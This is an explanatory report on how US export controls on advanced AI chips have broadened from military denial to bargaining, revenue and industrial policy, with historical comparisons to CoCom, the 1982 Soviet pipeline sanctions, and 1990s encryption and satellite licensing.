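# Mission creep in AI chip export controls, from security to bargaining and industrial policy

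## How chip export controls work and how to tell when their purpose changes

Export controls are rules on what may leave a country, who may receive it and on what conditions. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Officials said the aim was to stop China from using American computing power to modernise its armed forces. They have since used the controls for other purposes as well, trading them in negotiations with China, attaching payments to the sales they allow, and trying to influence where firms build data centres.

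Critics call this mission creep, meaning the use of a power for aims beyond those originally stated for it. Some people reply that the controls had mixed aims from the beginning, so their purpose hasn't changed. Others agree that the aims have changed but see nothing wrong with that, because they think a government with a valuable permission to give may reasonably bargain with it. Judging between these views requires knowing how the controls work and what purpose Congress stated for them.

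### Why a US rule can reach a chip made in Taiwan

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can cut others off. The supply chain for advanced AI chips has several. Nvidia, a California company, designs the most widely used chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them.

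Switching from Nvidia to a rival does little to help buyers avoid US export controls. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared the leading chips year by year and found that AMD's best 2025 model beat Nvidia's by 12% on 16-bit arithmetic, which is widely used in AI. They still expect no large shift in the market, partly because Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, remains ahead of its competitors. AMD is also American, so a buyer who switched would face the same US rules. The paper also cites an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese makers such as Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. This concentration of supply also interests people who want to govern AI through its hardware, though Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that it will not last.

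The US government uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over chips that never enter the United States, such as those shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* states that a foreign-made item falls under US export regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself a product of such technology or software. Leading chip factories depend on American tools and design software, so an advanced chip from TSMC will normally be covered.

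Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, records that the version of the rule for advanced chips now covers shipments to any country. A chip shipped from Taiwan to a German company in Germany is therefore within US jurisdiction, but ordinarily needs no licence.

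### Measuring a chip

The agency behind these rules is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs controls on civilian goods with military uses. To decide which chips count as advanced, it uses a number called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The doubled figure usually matches the operations per second on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying by it stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts.

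According to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 if, for example, it performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed that assumes many of the numbers are zero ("sparse" data), but BIS uses the speed for ordinary, dense data.

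Here is the calculation for three Nvidia chips, from the company's rated speeds:

| Chip | Trillion dense 16-bit operations per second | TPP (speed × 16) | Measured in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 |

The A100 exceeds the threshold by only 4%. The H100, at about 15,800, is more than three times the threshold. The newer H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues put Nvidia's best chip at 23.6 times the H20 and 3.54 times the H200. That makes an H200 worth about 6.7 H20s, which matches the ratio in the table.

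Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for export and deliberately kept its TPP just below 2,400, where a second tier of controls begins. The chip is 32 points under that threshold. BIS also limits "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon, to cover small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. The H20 is below that limit too. TPP doesn't measure memory, which AI systems rely on heavily, so two chips with the same TPP can differ a good deal in usefulness.

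### From classification to licence decision

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. It first classifies the chip on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items for which BIS may require a licence. The H200 belongs in entry 3A090.a because its TPP is above 4,800.

Whether the sale needs a licence also depends on the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, so the sale needs one. Since November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send the same chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless it is going to a company headquartered in the United States. A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country counts as Chinese under these rules.

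Nvidia must also check the customer against the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and people who need a licence even for goods that others can buy freely. For some of them, BIS adds a footnote that extends the foreign direct product rule, so that a factory outside the United States may need American permission to supply them. Huawei is the best-known case. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* recounts how the first Trump administration listed the company for diverting American technology to Iran. Officials later cited the danger that Chinese intelligence services would put back doors in Huawei's telecoms equipment, and used it to justify much wider restrictions. Both reasons concern security, but they are different, and Huawei stayed on the list when the reason changed.

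Nvidia can then apply, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Some lawyers regard this as a ban in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on stated criteria, with no presumption of refusal. The H200 faced a presumption of denial until January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because firms seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

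To get the milder review, Nvidia has to certify a number of things:

- The sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over a network, and Nvidia will list remote users from China and seven other places.
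- An independent American laboratory will test samples of every shipment in the United States before export.

The laboratory condition means the chips have to enter the United States and leave again, because an H200 shipped straight from Taiwan to Shanghai would still face a presumption of denial.

Congress told the President to rely on the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and on the Director of National Intelligence, so BIS does not decide alone. Under the licensing provisions of the US Code, Commerce must tell applicants why it refused them, and it must refuse any export that would significantly harm the US defence industrial base. Congress also set a goal, but not a deadline, of 30 days for a decision.

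BIS can impose a licence requirement without issuing a public rule by telling one company, in an is-informed letter, that a particular product or customer now requires a licence. The US government did this for the H20 in April 2025, although the chip was below every published threshold. The method is quick, which helps when a danger is urgent, but it gives outsiders very little evidence of why the government acted.

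Public rules are also hard to challenge before they take effect, because Congress exempted BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and hear objections first. Officials can therefore tighten or loosen controls on a chip overnight, and they keep wide discretion over each licence. This flexibility is useful against smugglers. It also gives licences their value in negotiations, because officials could not bargain over licences if a fixed formula decided who got them.

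### What Congress said the controls are for

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, allows the government to use export controls only to the extent necessary for two purposes. Summaries of the act usually focus on the first, which is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The second is to restrict items where this is needed to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States" or to meet its international obligations.

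Congress also listed preventing weapons proliferation, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, preserving American military superiority, strengthening the defence industrial base, and supporting human rights and democracy. In a separate paragraph, Congress stated that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, and that this leadership depends on American firms being competitive in global markets.

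So the statute leaves room for economic aims, though it is unclear how much. The paragraph on leadership mostly limits controls. It requires officials to keep checking how their controls affect American competitiveness so that they avoid damaging it, which is a reason for fewer controls rather than for using controls as a business strategy. But the next section directs the President to maintain US technological leadership and strengthen the industrial base *in exercising* the power, which sounds much more like a positive goal. Congress also required officials to use the authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" it had listed, which would be almost impossible if taken literally, because the objectives conflict.

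This is the best evidence, though not the only evidence, for the view that the aims were mixed from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes balancing security and export competitiveness as a problem that Congress and the executive had faced for decades. The mission statement printed under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) lists "economic objectives" alongside national security and foreign policy.

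ECRA's purposes are broad, but they do not include raising money, and Congress separately barred fees for licence applications. They do not include winning trade concessions either, although a lawyer could try to fit those under foreign policy. The statute's breadth also does not show why officials adopted a particular rule. If they defended a chip control on military grounds alone, it is fair to judge later changes against that defence.

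### Four uses and four questions

Just Security describes a security tool that has turned into a flexible instrument for many kinds of policy. It helps to separate four uses.

The original purpose is denial, which means keeping a dangerous capability from a particular user. Bargaining use means tightening, loosening or threatening a control to obtain something unrelated to the risk it addresses. The clearest example is ethane, a petrochemical gas that is widely available elsewhere and has no close link to weapons. The United States restricted ethane exports to China in mid-2025 and lifted the restriction days later, after trade talks. Revenue use makes permission to export depend on a payment to the government. Industrial steering uses a control to decide where firms invest, build or sell, or which firms gain.

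A single rule can serve several purposes, so it makes more sense to examine its conditions one at a time than to sort whole policies into "security" and "not security." In the January 2026 rule on the H200, the screening of remote users serves denial. The promise not to delay American orders looks more like industrial steering, although BIS defends it as a way to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking that of the United States.

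Four questions help with that:

1. What aim did officials state?
2. What did anyone give in exchange for relief from the control?
3. Did the change follow new evidence of risk?
4. Whom did the government exempt?

The stated aim of a control is weak evidence on its own, because officials who need ECRA's authority have every reason to mention national security, whatever else they want. It mainly provides a baseline for comparison. The concessions made in return for a licence are better evidence. A buyer who accepts inspections lowers the risk that justified the control, as does a foreign government that tightens its own rules against smuggling, but a buyer's promise to invest in American factories does not. A missing public explanation does not prove that there was no reason, since some of the evidence is classified. Exemptions are easy to find in a rule but can be hard to interpret. American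 companies may be exempt because they pose a lower risk of diversion, as a favour to them, or quite possibly for both reasons.

None of the four treats a wider rule as suspicious in itself. A control that never changed would soon stop working, because buyers and sellers look for ways around it. The first chip rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data connection of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections, and sold them legally in China. A year later BIS closed the gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), which expanded the scope of the controls but kept the national security objectives BIS had already given. This was adaptation rather than drift, because the new limits targeted a visible workaround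 and relief from them was not for sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes a similar claim about its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new restriction "a logical extension of existing controls" because Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could rent time on them in other countries. This reasoning is sound but limited, and it has to be tested against the rule's details, including its exemptions.

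The questions apply to loosening as well. Congress recognised in ECRA that one country's export controls work less well when buyers can get the same goods elsewhere. Officials who relax a limit because a foreign chip has caught up are still judging the control by whether it denies buyers a capability. They are bargaining if they relax it because the other side has resumed mineral shipments, with no change in what the chip can do or who will use it.

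## CoCom and the Soviet gas pipeline dispute of 1982

American officials were bargaining with export controls long before AI chips existed. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from helping the Soviet Union build a gas pipeline. It bypassed CoCom, the joint system of export controls that the United States ran with its allies, and ended up in a quarrel with them.

### An embargo by unanimous consent

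The joint system was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including Canada, West Germany and Japan. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency that advised Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the founders had ever put their agreement in writing. Members promised to follow licensing rules they had all accepted, but no treaty bound them and CoCom could not punish anyone. It met in secret, partly because publicity at home might have forced some governments to leave.

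CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about weapons or uranium and mostly argued about goods such as computers and jet engines, which have civilian uses but can also help an army.

CoCom's embargo list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 by January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958, then settled at around 150. These are outside estimates pieced together from national lists and interviews, and item counts are a crude measure because some entries are much broader than others. Still, the changes are large, and the unanimity requirement didn't prevent the early growth.

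Money probably helps to explain why. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Congress later threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, though no president ever carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. A veto is not much of a restraint when the members who hold it depend on the country they would be vetoing, and it became a better one as Europe recovered. (The end of the fighting in Korea also made a shorter list easier to accept.)

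Members could also ask for exceptions. A company that wanted to sell a listed item applied to its own government, which took the request to CoCom, where any member could block it. Members rarely did. In 1977, CoCom rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

The United States also requested the most exceptions, including about half of those CoCom approved between 1971 and 1975, largely because American companies led the world in computers. Some Europeans suspected that American officials delayed other countries' requests to give American firms a head start, which would have been industrial policy. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* offers a bureaucratic explanation for the delays. CoCom expected an answer within 18 days, but the American review involved several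 departments, and some of the officials responsible didn't know about the deadline.

### Embargo, economic warfare and linkage

*Economic Containment*, a history of CoCom by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, distinguishes several strategies for trading with an adversary. A strategic embargo withholds goods that would directly strengthen the other side's armed forces. Economic warfare withholds far more, to weaken the economy that pays for those forces. Linkage makes trade depend on how the other government behaves. Officials might tighten controls after an invasion, or loosen them in return for an arms agreement.

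A strategic embargo is the narrow form of denial, and linkage is close to what this report calls bargaining use. Economic warfare is harder to classify because it also aims at denial, but of almost anything useful to the adversary.

Most of the allies had agreed, some reluctantly, to a strategic embargo. American officials often wanted broader controls, which they could still defend on military grounds. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe a 1976 report, influential in the Pentagon, that recommended controlling know-how as well as finished products. It even argued for restricting computers in commercial use, on the grounds that they improved the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets to exploit advanced technology. That reasoning could justify restricting almost any modern technology.

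Linkage, the use of export controls to influence Soviet policy, was more open. Some of President Carter's advisers wanted to control goods that CoCom allowed in order to influence Soviet behaviour, while State Department officials sometimes wanted to relax controls to encourage arms agreements. In July 1978 Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but a French firm eventually got the contract.

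### The pipeline sanctions

The pipeline was to bring gas from West Siberia to West Germany, France, Italy and other countries. Their governments wanted to rely less on oil from OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, and wanted the equipment orders during a recession. The Reagan administration thought the project would make Europe dependent on Soviet gas and earn Moscow hard currency. It had few ways to stop the pipeline, since American companies didn't make the wide steel pipe. They did make pipelaying machines, and General Electric supplied rotors and blades for the turbines that would pump the gas.

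In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. On 29 December President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible, required licences for exports of oil and gas equipment, and suspended licensing for Soviet customers, which amounted to an embargo. The embargo blocked a Caterpillar order for 200 pipelayers and stopped European turbine makers from using General Electric's parts in the machines they had contracted to deliver.

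On 22 June 1982 the administration extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies, even for products with no American parts, and applied it to contracts that those companies had already signed, according to OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983). The administration was claiming authority over goods that had never been in the United States, as the US government now does for chips made in Taiwan under the foreign direct product rule.

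The allies refused to comply. Within four days the foreign ministers of the European Economic Community had called the ban a breach of international law. France and Britain ordered their companies to honour their contracts, and Italy announced that Italian contracts would go ahead. On 26 August Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, shipped three compressors under a French order, despite an American order not to. The US Commerce Department immediately cut off Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, a nationalised French company, from all American goods, services and technology.

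Officials soon narrowed the ban on Dresser France to oil and gas goods and technology, and imposed the same narrower ban on British, Italian and West German firms. They lifted all the sanctions on 13 November.

The United States, not CoCom, decided on the pipeline sanctions. They were foreign policy controls, which a president could impose without the agreement of any ally. Congress had separated these from national security controls in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the division survives in the two purposes of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. CoCom began to consider whether oil and gas equipment belonged on its own list only after the sanctions.

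Even the aim was unclear. OTA counted five justifications from American officials:

- to protest against the Soviet role in Poland
- to protest against the alleged use of slave labour on the pipeline
- to keep Western Europe from depending on Soviet gas
- to hold back Soviet economic development
- to deny Moscow the income from gas sales

None of the five aims was that of a strategic embargo. The two protests are closest to linkage, and the last two aims are economic warfare. Preventing dependence on Soviet gas was a security aim, but it concerned the security of Western Europe, whose governments had considered the same risk and accepted it.

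The sanctions began as a response to repression in Poland but became a way of extracting promises from France and West Germany. Moscow had conceded nothing when they ended. Instead, Reagan announced that the allies had agreed to study a common policy on Soviet energy, credit and strategic exports, and to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas in the meantime. The allies gave up little by this promise, because demand for the gas had already fallen. The French government later denied being party to any such deal.

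### What it cost, and what the veto prevented

Intelligence reports suggested that the pipeline may have been delayed somewhat, but large Soviet projects usually ran late anyway, and the existing pipelines had spare capacity to deliver more gas. Even their strongest supporters did not claim that the sanctions would stop the project.

The harm to the United States is easier to see. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that Komatsu of Japan took most of the Soviet market share that Caterpillar lost while waiting for licences. American companies complained that foreign customers would see them as unreliable suppliers. Margaret Thatcher, whose country was already losing jobs, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister accused the United States of economic warfare against its own allies.

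Europeans also complained, fairly, that Reagan's policy exempted American farmers while European engineering firms bore much of the cost. He had lifted Carter's embargo on grain, the one export in which the United States dominated the Soviet market, but asked the allies to give up sales of energy equipment, in which they had more at stake.

CoCom survived the dispute, and in 1983 its members were still accepting tighter controls where the United States could show that the Soviet military had used a particular technology to make or deploy weapons. The administration attributed this cooperation to the strong signal it had sent over the pipeline, while many of the observers cited by OTA attributed it to the evidence of military use. I think the observers' explanation is more convincing, because the allies responded to specific military cases but showed little sign of adopting the broader American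 idea of what counted as military.

In an earlier dispute, in 1962, the United States wanted its allies to stop selling wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would veto it in CoCom. West Germany gave in and forced its companies to cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the NATO directive, and Italy and Japan remained free to sell. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe.

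In both 1962 and 1982, CoCom's unanimity rule kept the United States from using the shared list to pursue a foreign policy aim. The United States could still act through NATO or its own laws, but doing so meant acting without the allies' consent, and in 1982 the lack of consent was enough to defeat the policy in less than a year.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Allied governments behaved differently when the breach was plainly military. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment that CoCom restricted. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers for submarines, which became harder for NATO to track. Galeev and Sastry explain in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the Norwegian paperwork described the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, while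 the Japanese paperwork described an older model that CoCom did not restrict.

The case became a scandal in 1987. The United States penalised both suppliers, and Japan tightened its export law that year instead of defending the sale. Everyone accepted that submarine propellers were a military matter. Every member had approved the list that included the equipment, and the sale harmed the whole alliance.

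The Toshiba case was about more than denying technology to the Soviets. Galeev and Sastry attribute the harsh American reaction partly to fear of Japanese competition in technology, and note that other serious diversions drew no comparable response. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down at first, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar machines. The French government excused that breach partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well."

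### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participating countries, including Russia. They maintain a common list of sensitive goods and exchange information about exports, but the arrangement is not directed at any particular country. Each government decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are on the list, but members are not obliged to keep them from China, so the United States had to negotiate separately with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking tools.

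Some former officials and analysts want a new CoCom for China and Russia. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it, partly because they expect that a formal body would tempt the United States to add aims such as human rights and supply chain security. CoCom's record gives some reason to doubt this, since its members kept the pipeline off their list. Their other objection, that governments may decline to join because they trade so much with China, is harder to answer. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10% of the CoCom countries' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

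## Encryption and satellite export controls in the 1990s

As the Cold War ended, American officials found new uses for export controls on encryption software and communications satellites. Companies sold both products mainly to civilians, but US law treated them as munitions, like missiles and rifles. Officials used encryption licences to influence how American companies designed their products. They used satellite licences to discourage China from selling missiles and to protect American rocket companies from a cheaper competitor.

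### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, so the State Department controlled its export through the US Munitions List, the catalogue of military goods. American intelligence agencies also read foreign communications and didn't want companies to make that harder by selling strong encryption abroad.

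By the 1990s, banks and online shops needed encryption too. Goods with both military and civilian uses normally belonged on the less restrictive Commerce Control List, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explained.

The State Department made it fairly easy to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many.

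Computers can try keys very quickly. In July 1998 a machine that had cost the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It tried about 90 billion keys per second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in about nine days. The 40-bit limit therefore let foreigners buy American encryption that an intelligence agency could break easily.

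### The 1996 bargain

The Clinton administration wanted a way to read encrypted messages that didn't depend on weak keys. Under key escrow, a third party holds a copy of the user's key and gives it to the authorities when the law requires. Key recovery is a broader term for any design that lets someone other than the user obtain the key or the message. In 1993 the administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys government agencies would hold, but hardly anyone wanted to buy it. EPIC, a privacy group, saw the 1996 plan as another attempt at the same thing.

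Vice President Gore announced the plan on 1 October 1996. Commerce took over commercial encryption from the State Department at the end of December, and its export control agency (now called BIS) offered these terms in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996):

| Product | Terms of export |
|---|---|
| Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits | Free export after one review |
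| Products with keys of up to 56 bits and no key recovery | Six-month permissions until the end of 1998, if the firm was carrying out an approved plan for key recovery |
| Products with key recovery and keys of any length | Export to all but seven countries after one review and approval of whoever would hold the keys |

Everything else still needed a licence, which officials would consider case by case.

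Permission to export 56-bit encryption was part of a bargain. In return, a firm had to submit a business and marketing plan describing how it would develop, produce or sell products with key recovery. Officials would judge the firm's good faith by such things as the size of its research budget and how soon it would name someone to hold the keys, then check its progress against agreed milestones every six months. Washington Technology's *Encryption Export Rules Demand Key Recovery* (1997) reported that exporters would have to replace their 56-bit products within two years with ones that had key recovery.

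Officials defined a recoverable product as one that let them read messages, under legal authority, "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user." With such a product, investigators would not need to break the encryption.

In his 1996 *Statement of the Vice President*, Gore promised that Americans would remain free to use any encryption they liked at home. This was legally true, but companies disliked paying to develop separate products for Americans and foreigners. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* concluded that the administration was using export controls to influence what encryption was available inside the United States. Congress had not required key recovery in domestic products, and the administration was trying to get it through export law.

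The bargain can reasonably be defended because its condition was related to the stated risk, unlike a demand for factories or minerals. President Clinton had said openly that encryption could help foreign adversaries and international criminals, and key recovery would have made some of their messages readable. The bargain also made 56-bit products easier to export than before.

A 56-bit program was equally hard to break whether or not the company selling it had an approved plan. Officials accepted the risk of the sale in return for a promise about future products. This was bargaining over product design, and it comes close to industrial steering, though officials wanted access to messages rather than an advantage for American firms.

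Officials also excluded encryption from the usual review of whether foreign buyers could get similar goods elsewhere. Clinton had determined that exports might do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and that the evidence was too sensitive to disclose or litigate. This made the policy very hard to test when its main weakness was the availability of foreign products.

### Bernstein and the end of key recovery

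Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government was requiring him to get permission to speak.

Judge Marilyn Patel agreed in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code, and later that year she held the State Department's licensing scheme unconstitutional. The administration had by then moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and Patel ruled against them in 1997. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling two to one in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences and that applicants had no right to challenge a refusal in court.

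Bernstein's victory did not settle whether the government could restrict the export of encryption software. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not finally decide the export question either. A judge dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003.

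The lawsuits exposed how odd the rules were. Commerce officials exempted source code printed in a book but controlled the same code on a diskette. They knew that people could scan printed code back into a computer, and reserved the right to restrict printed code too. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular American encryption program, exported its source code as printed books and scanned them in Norway.

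Foreign programmers were writing their own encryption. A June 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Not all of them were good, but at least 167 used algorithms stronger than 56-bit encryption. A foreign bank that wanted strong encryption without key recovery could buy it from a non-American company. American companies complained that they were losing sales with no benefit to security.

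The administration eased the controls in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products again in 1998 and stopped demanding key recovery plans in return. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption with keys of any length to private customers in most of the world after a technical review, and sell retail encryption products to foreign governments as well. The embargo on seven countries and some reporting requirements remained.

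It is hard to say how much of this the courts caused. The administration announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after losing in the Ninth Circuit. By then, more than half of the House of Representatives had also sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls, and the industry had been lobbying for years. Foreign encryption products probably mattered most, because they would have weakened the controls even if the government had won every case.

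### Satellites as a reward for good behaviour

Commercial satellites were also on the Munitions List, and American companies built most of them. In 1986 the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and several other launch failures left satellite owners short of rockets. China offered its Long March rockets at low prices. In 1988 the Hong Kong company AsiaSat and the Australian company Aussat chose them to launch three satellites made by the American company Hughes. Since the satellites had to go to China for launch, Hughes needed export licences.

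President Reagan approved the licences that September, after Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci visited Beijing to complain about Chinese missile sales to the Middle East. Administration officials told Congress that the talks had gone well and warned that blocking the licences could undo the progress. In *The international trade in launch services*, van Fenema (1999) regards this as a veiled trade. Ten years later, a senior State Department official openly told Congress that three administrations had used launches as a "carrot" to improve China's conduct on missiles.

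After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress barred satellite exports to China for launch unless the president found that they served the national interest. Kan (2003), in *China*, a chronology for the Congressional Research Service, counts 13 such waivers for 20 satellite projects. Missile sales led to separate sanctions, followed by promises from China and then relief:

- In June 1991 the United States stopped new launch licences because Chinese companies had sent missile technology to Pakistan. It lifted the sanctions in March 1992 after China promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international agreement to limit missile exports.
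- In August 1993 it imposed sanctions again over transfers to Pakistan, and lifted them in November 1994 after a more specific promise.
- In November 2000 it agreed to resume processing licences after China promised not to help any country build missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. It imposed new sanctions in September 2001.

Stopping missile sales was a security aim, but launching an Australian television satellite in China wouldn't help Pakistan build missiles. That makes these licences an example of bargaining, though a fairly defensible one. China Great Wall, which sold the launches, was also one of the companies sanctioned for missile transfers, so the penalty fell partly on the offender. American law also required some of the sanctions. The results were mixed at best, since American officials kept finding new transfers after China had made its promises.

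### Quotas and prices for Chinese launches

Reagan's decision pleased Hughes but alarmed the American rocket makers Martin Marietta and General Dynamics, which had only recently entered the commercial market. They argued that they couldn't compete with a state-owned company that set prices without regard to cost. The administration therefore made the licences conditional on a trade agreement with China, as well as agreements on protecting American technology and on liability for accidents.

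A State Department official told Congress that because the satellites were American, the United States could use the licences to demand terms for China's whole international launch business, including launches of satellites built by other countries. If the satellites had been British, the official said, the United States could perhaps have vetoed the export in CoCom, but it might not have been able to insist on a trade agreement first.

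American launch companies wanted to limit China to one foreign launch a year. China said it could manage four, about a quarter of the expected market. The January 1989 agreement allowed China to launch nine satellites through 1994, about one and a half a year, and required Chinese prices to be "on a par" with those of Western companies.

The price rule soon led to a dispute. In 1989 Arianespace, the European launch company, offered to launch a satellite for Arabsat, a group of Arab states, for $50 million. China Great Wall offered $35 million and won the contract. Arianespace then cut its price to $34 million, China Great Wall cut its own to $25 million, and Arianespace complained to the American and French governments that the Chinese price was unfair.

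Arabsat switched back to Arianespace in March 1991. The satellite was French but contained American equipment, so it needed export licences from both countries, and van Fenema thinks the risk of refusal must have influenced the decision. Extra costs would also have reduced the saving from a Chinese launch. The American control may therefore have helped a European company take a contract from a Chinese competitor.

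Van Fenema points out another flaw in the price rule. If China's costs really were lower, raising its prices to Western levels made the satellite owner pay more, and either sent the owner to an American rocket or gave China a larger profit.

A second agreement in 1995 raised the quota to 11 satellites for high orbits, plus four left over from the first agreement. It was also clearer about prices than the first. The two governments would normally hold special consultations only if a Chinese bid differed from a Western one by more than 15% (text reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency). *U.S. National Space Policy and Bilateral Launch Service Agreements* (Burnett and Lihani, 1996) describes similar agreements with Russia and Ukraine, and notes that under Clinton's space policy, the United States expected to let them all expire.

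This was industrial policy, though officials gave a security argument for it. American armed forces needed rockets to launch their satellites, and a healthy commercial launch industry would help provide them. That might justify some support for the industry, but it doesn't explain why the support should be a minimum price for Chinese launches. In March 1998 a White House memo proposed offering China a larger launch quota in return for more cooperation on missiles, although officials had introduced the quota to protect American companies.

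### Loral, Hughes and the Cox report

On 15 February 1996 a Long March rocket crashed near its launch site, killing at least six people and destroying a satellite made by the American company Loral. It was the third American-made satellite China had lost in four years. Insurers wanted outsiders to confirm that China had found the cause, so a Loral executive chaired a review committee that included engineers from Hughes.

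The committee met in California and then in Beijing, where 22 Chinese participants took part. It interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians with no American officials present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral admitted that the committee gave China a report before consulting the State Department, but insisted that China had found the fault, a bad solder joint, by itself and had received no important technology.

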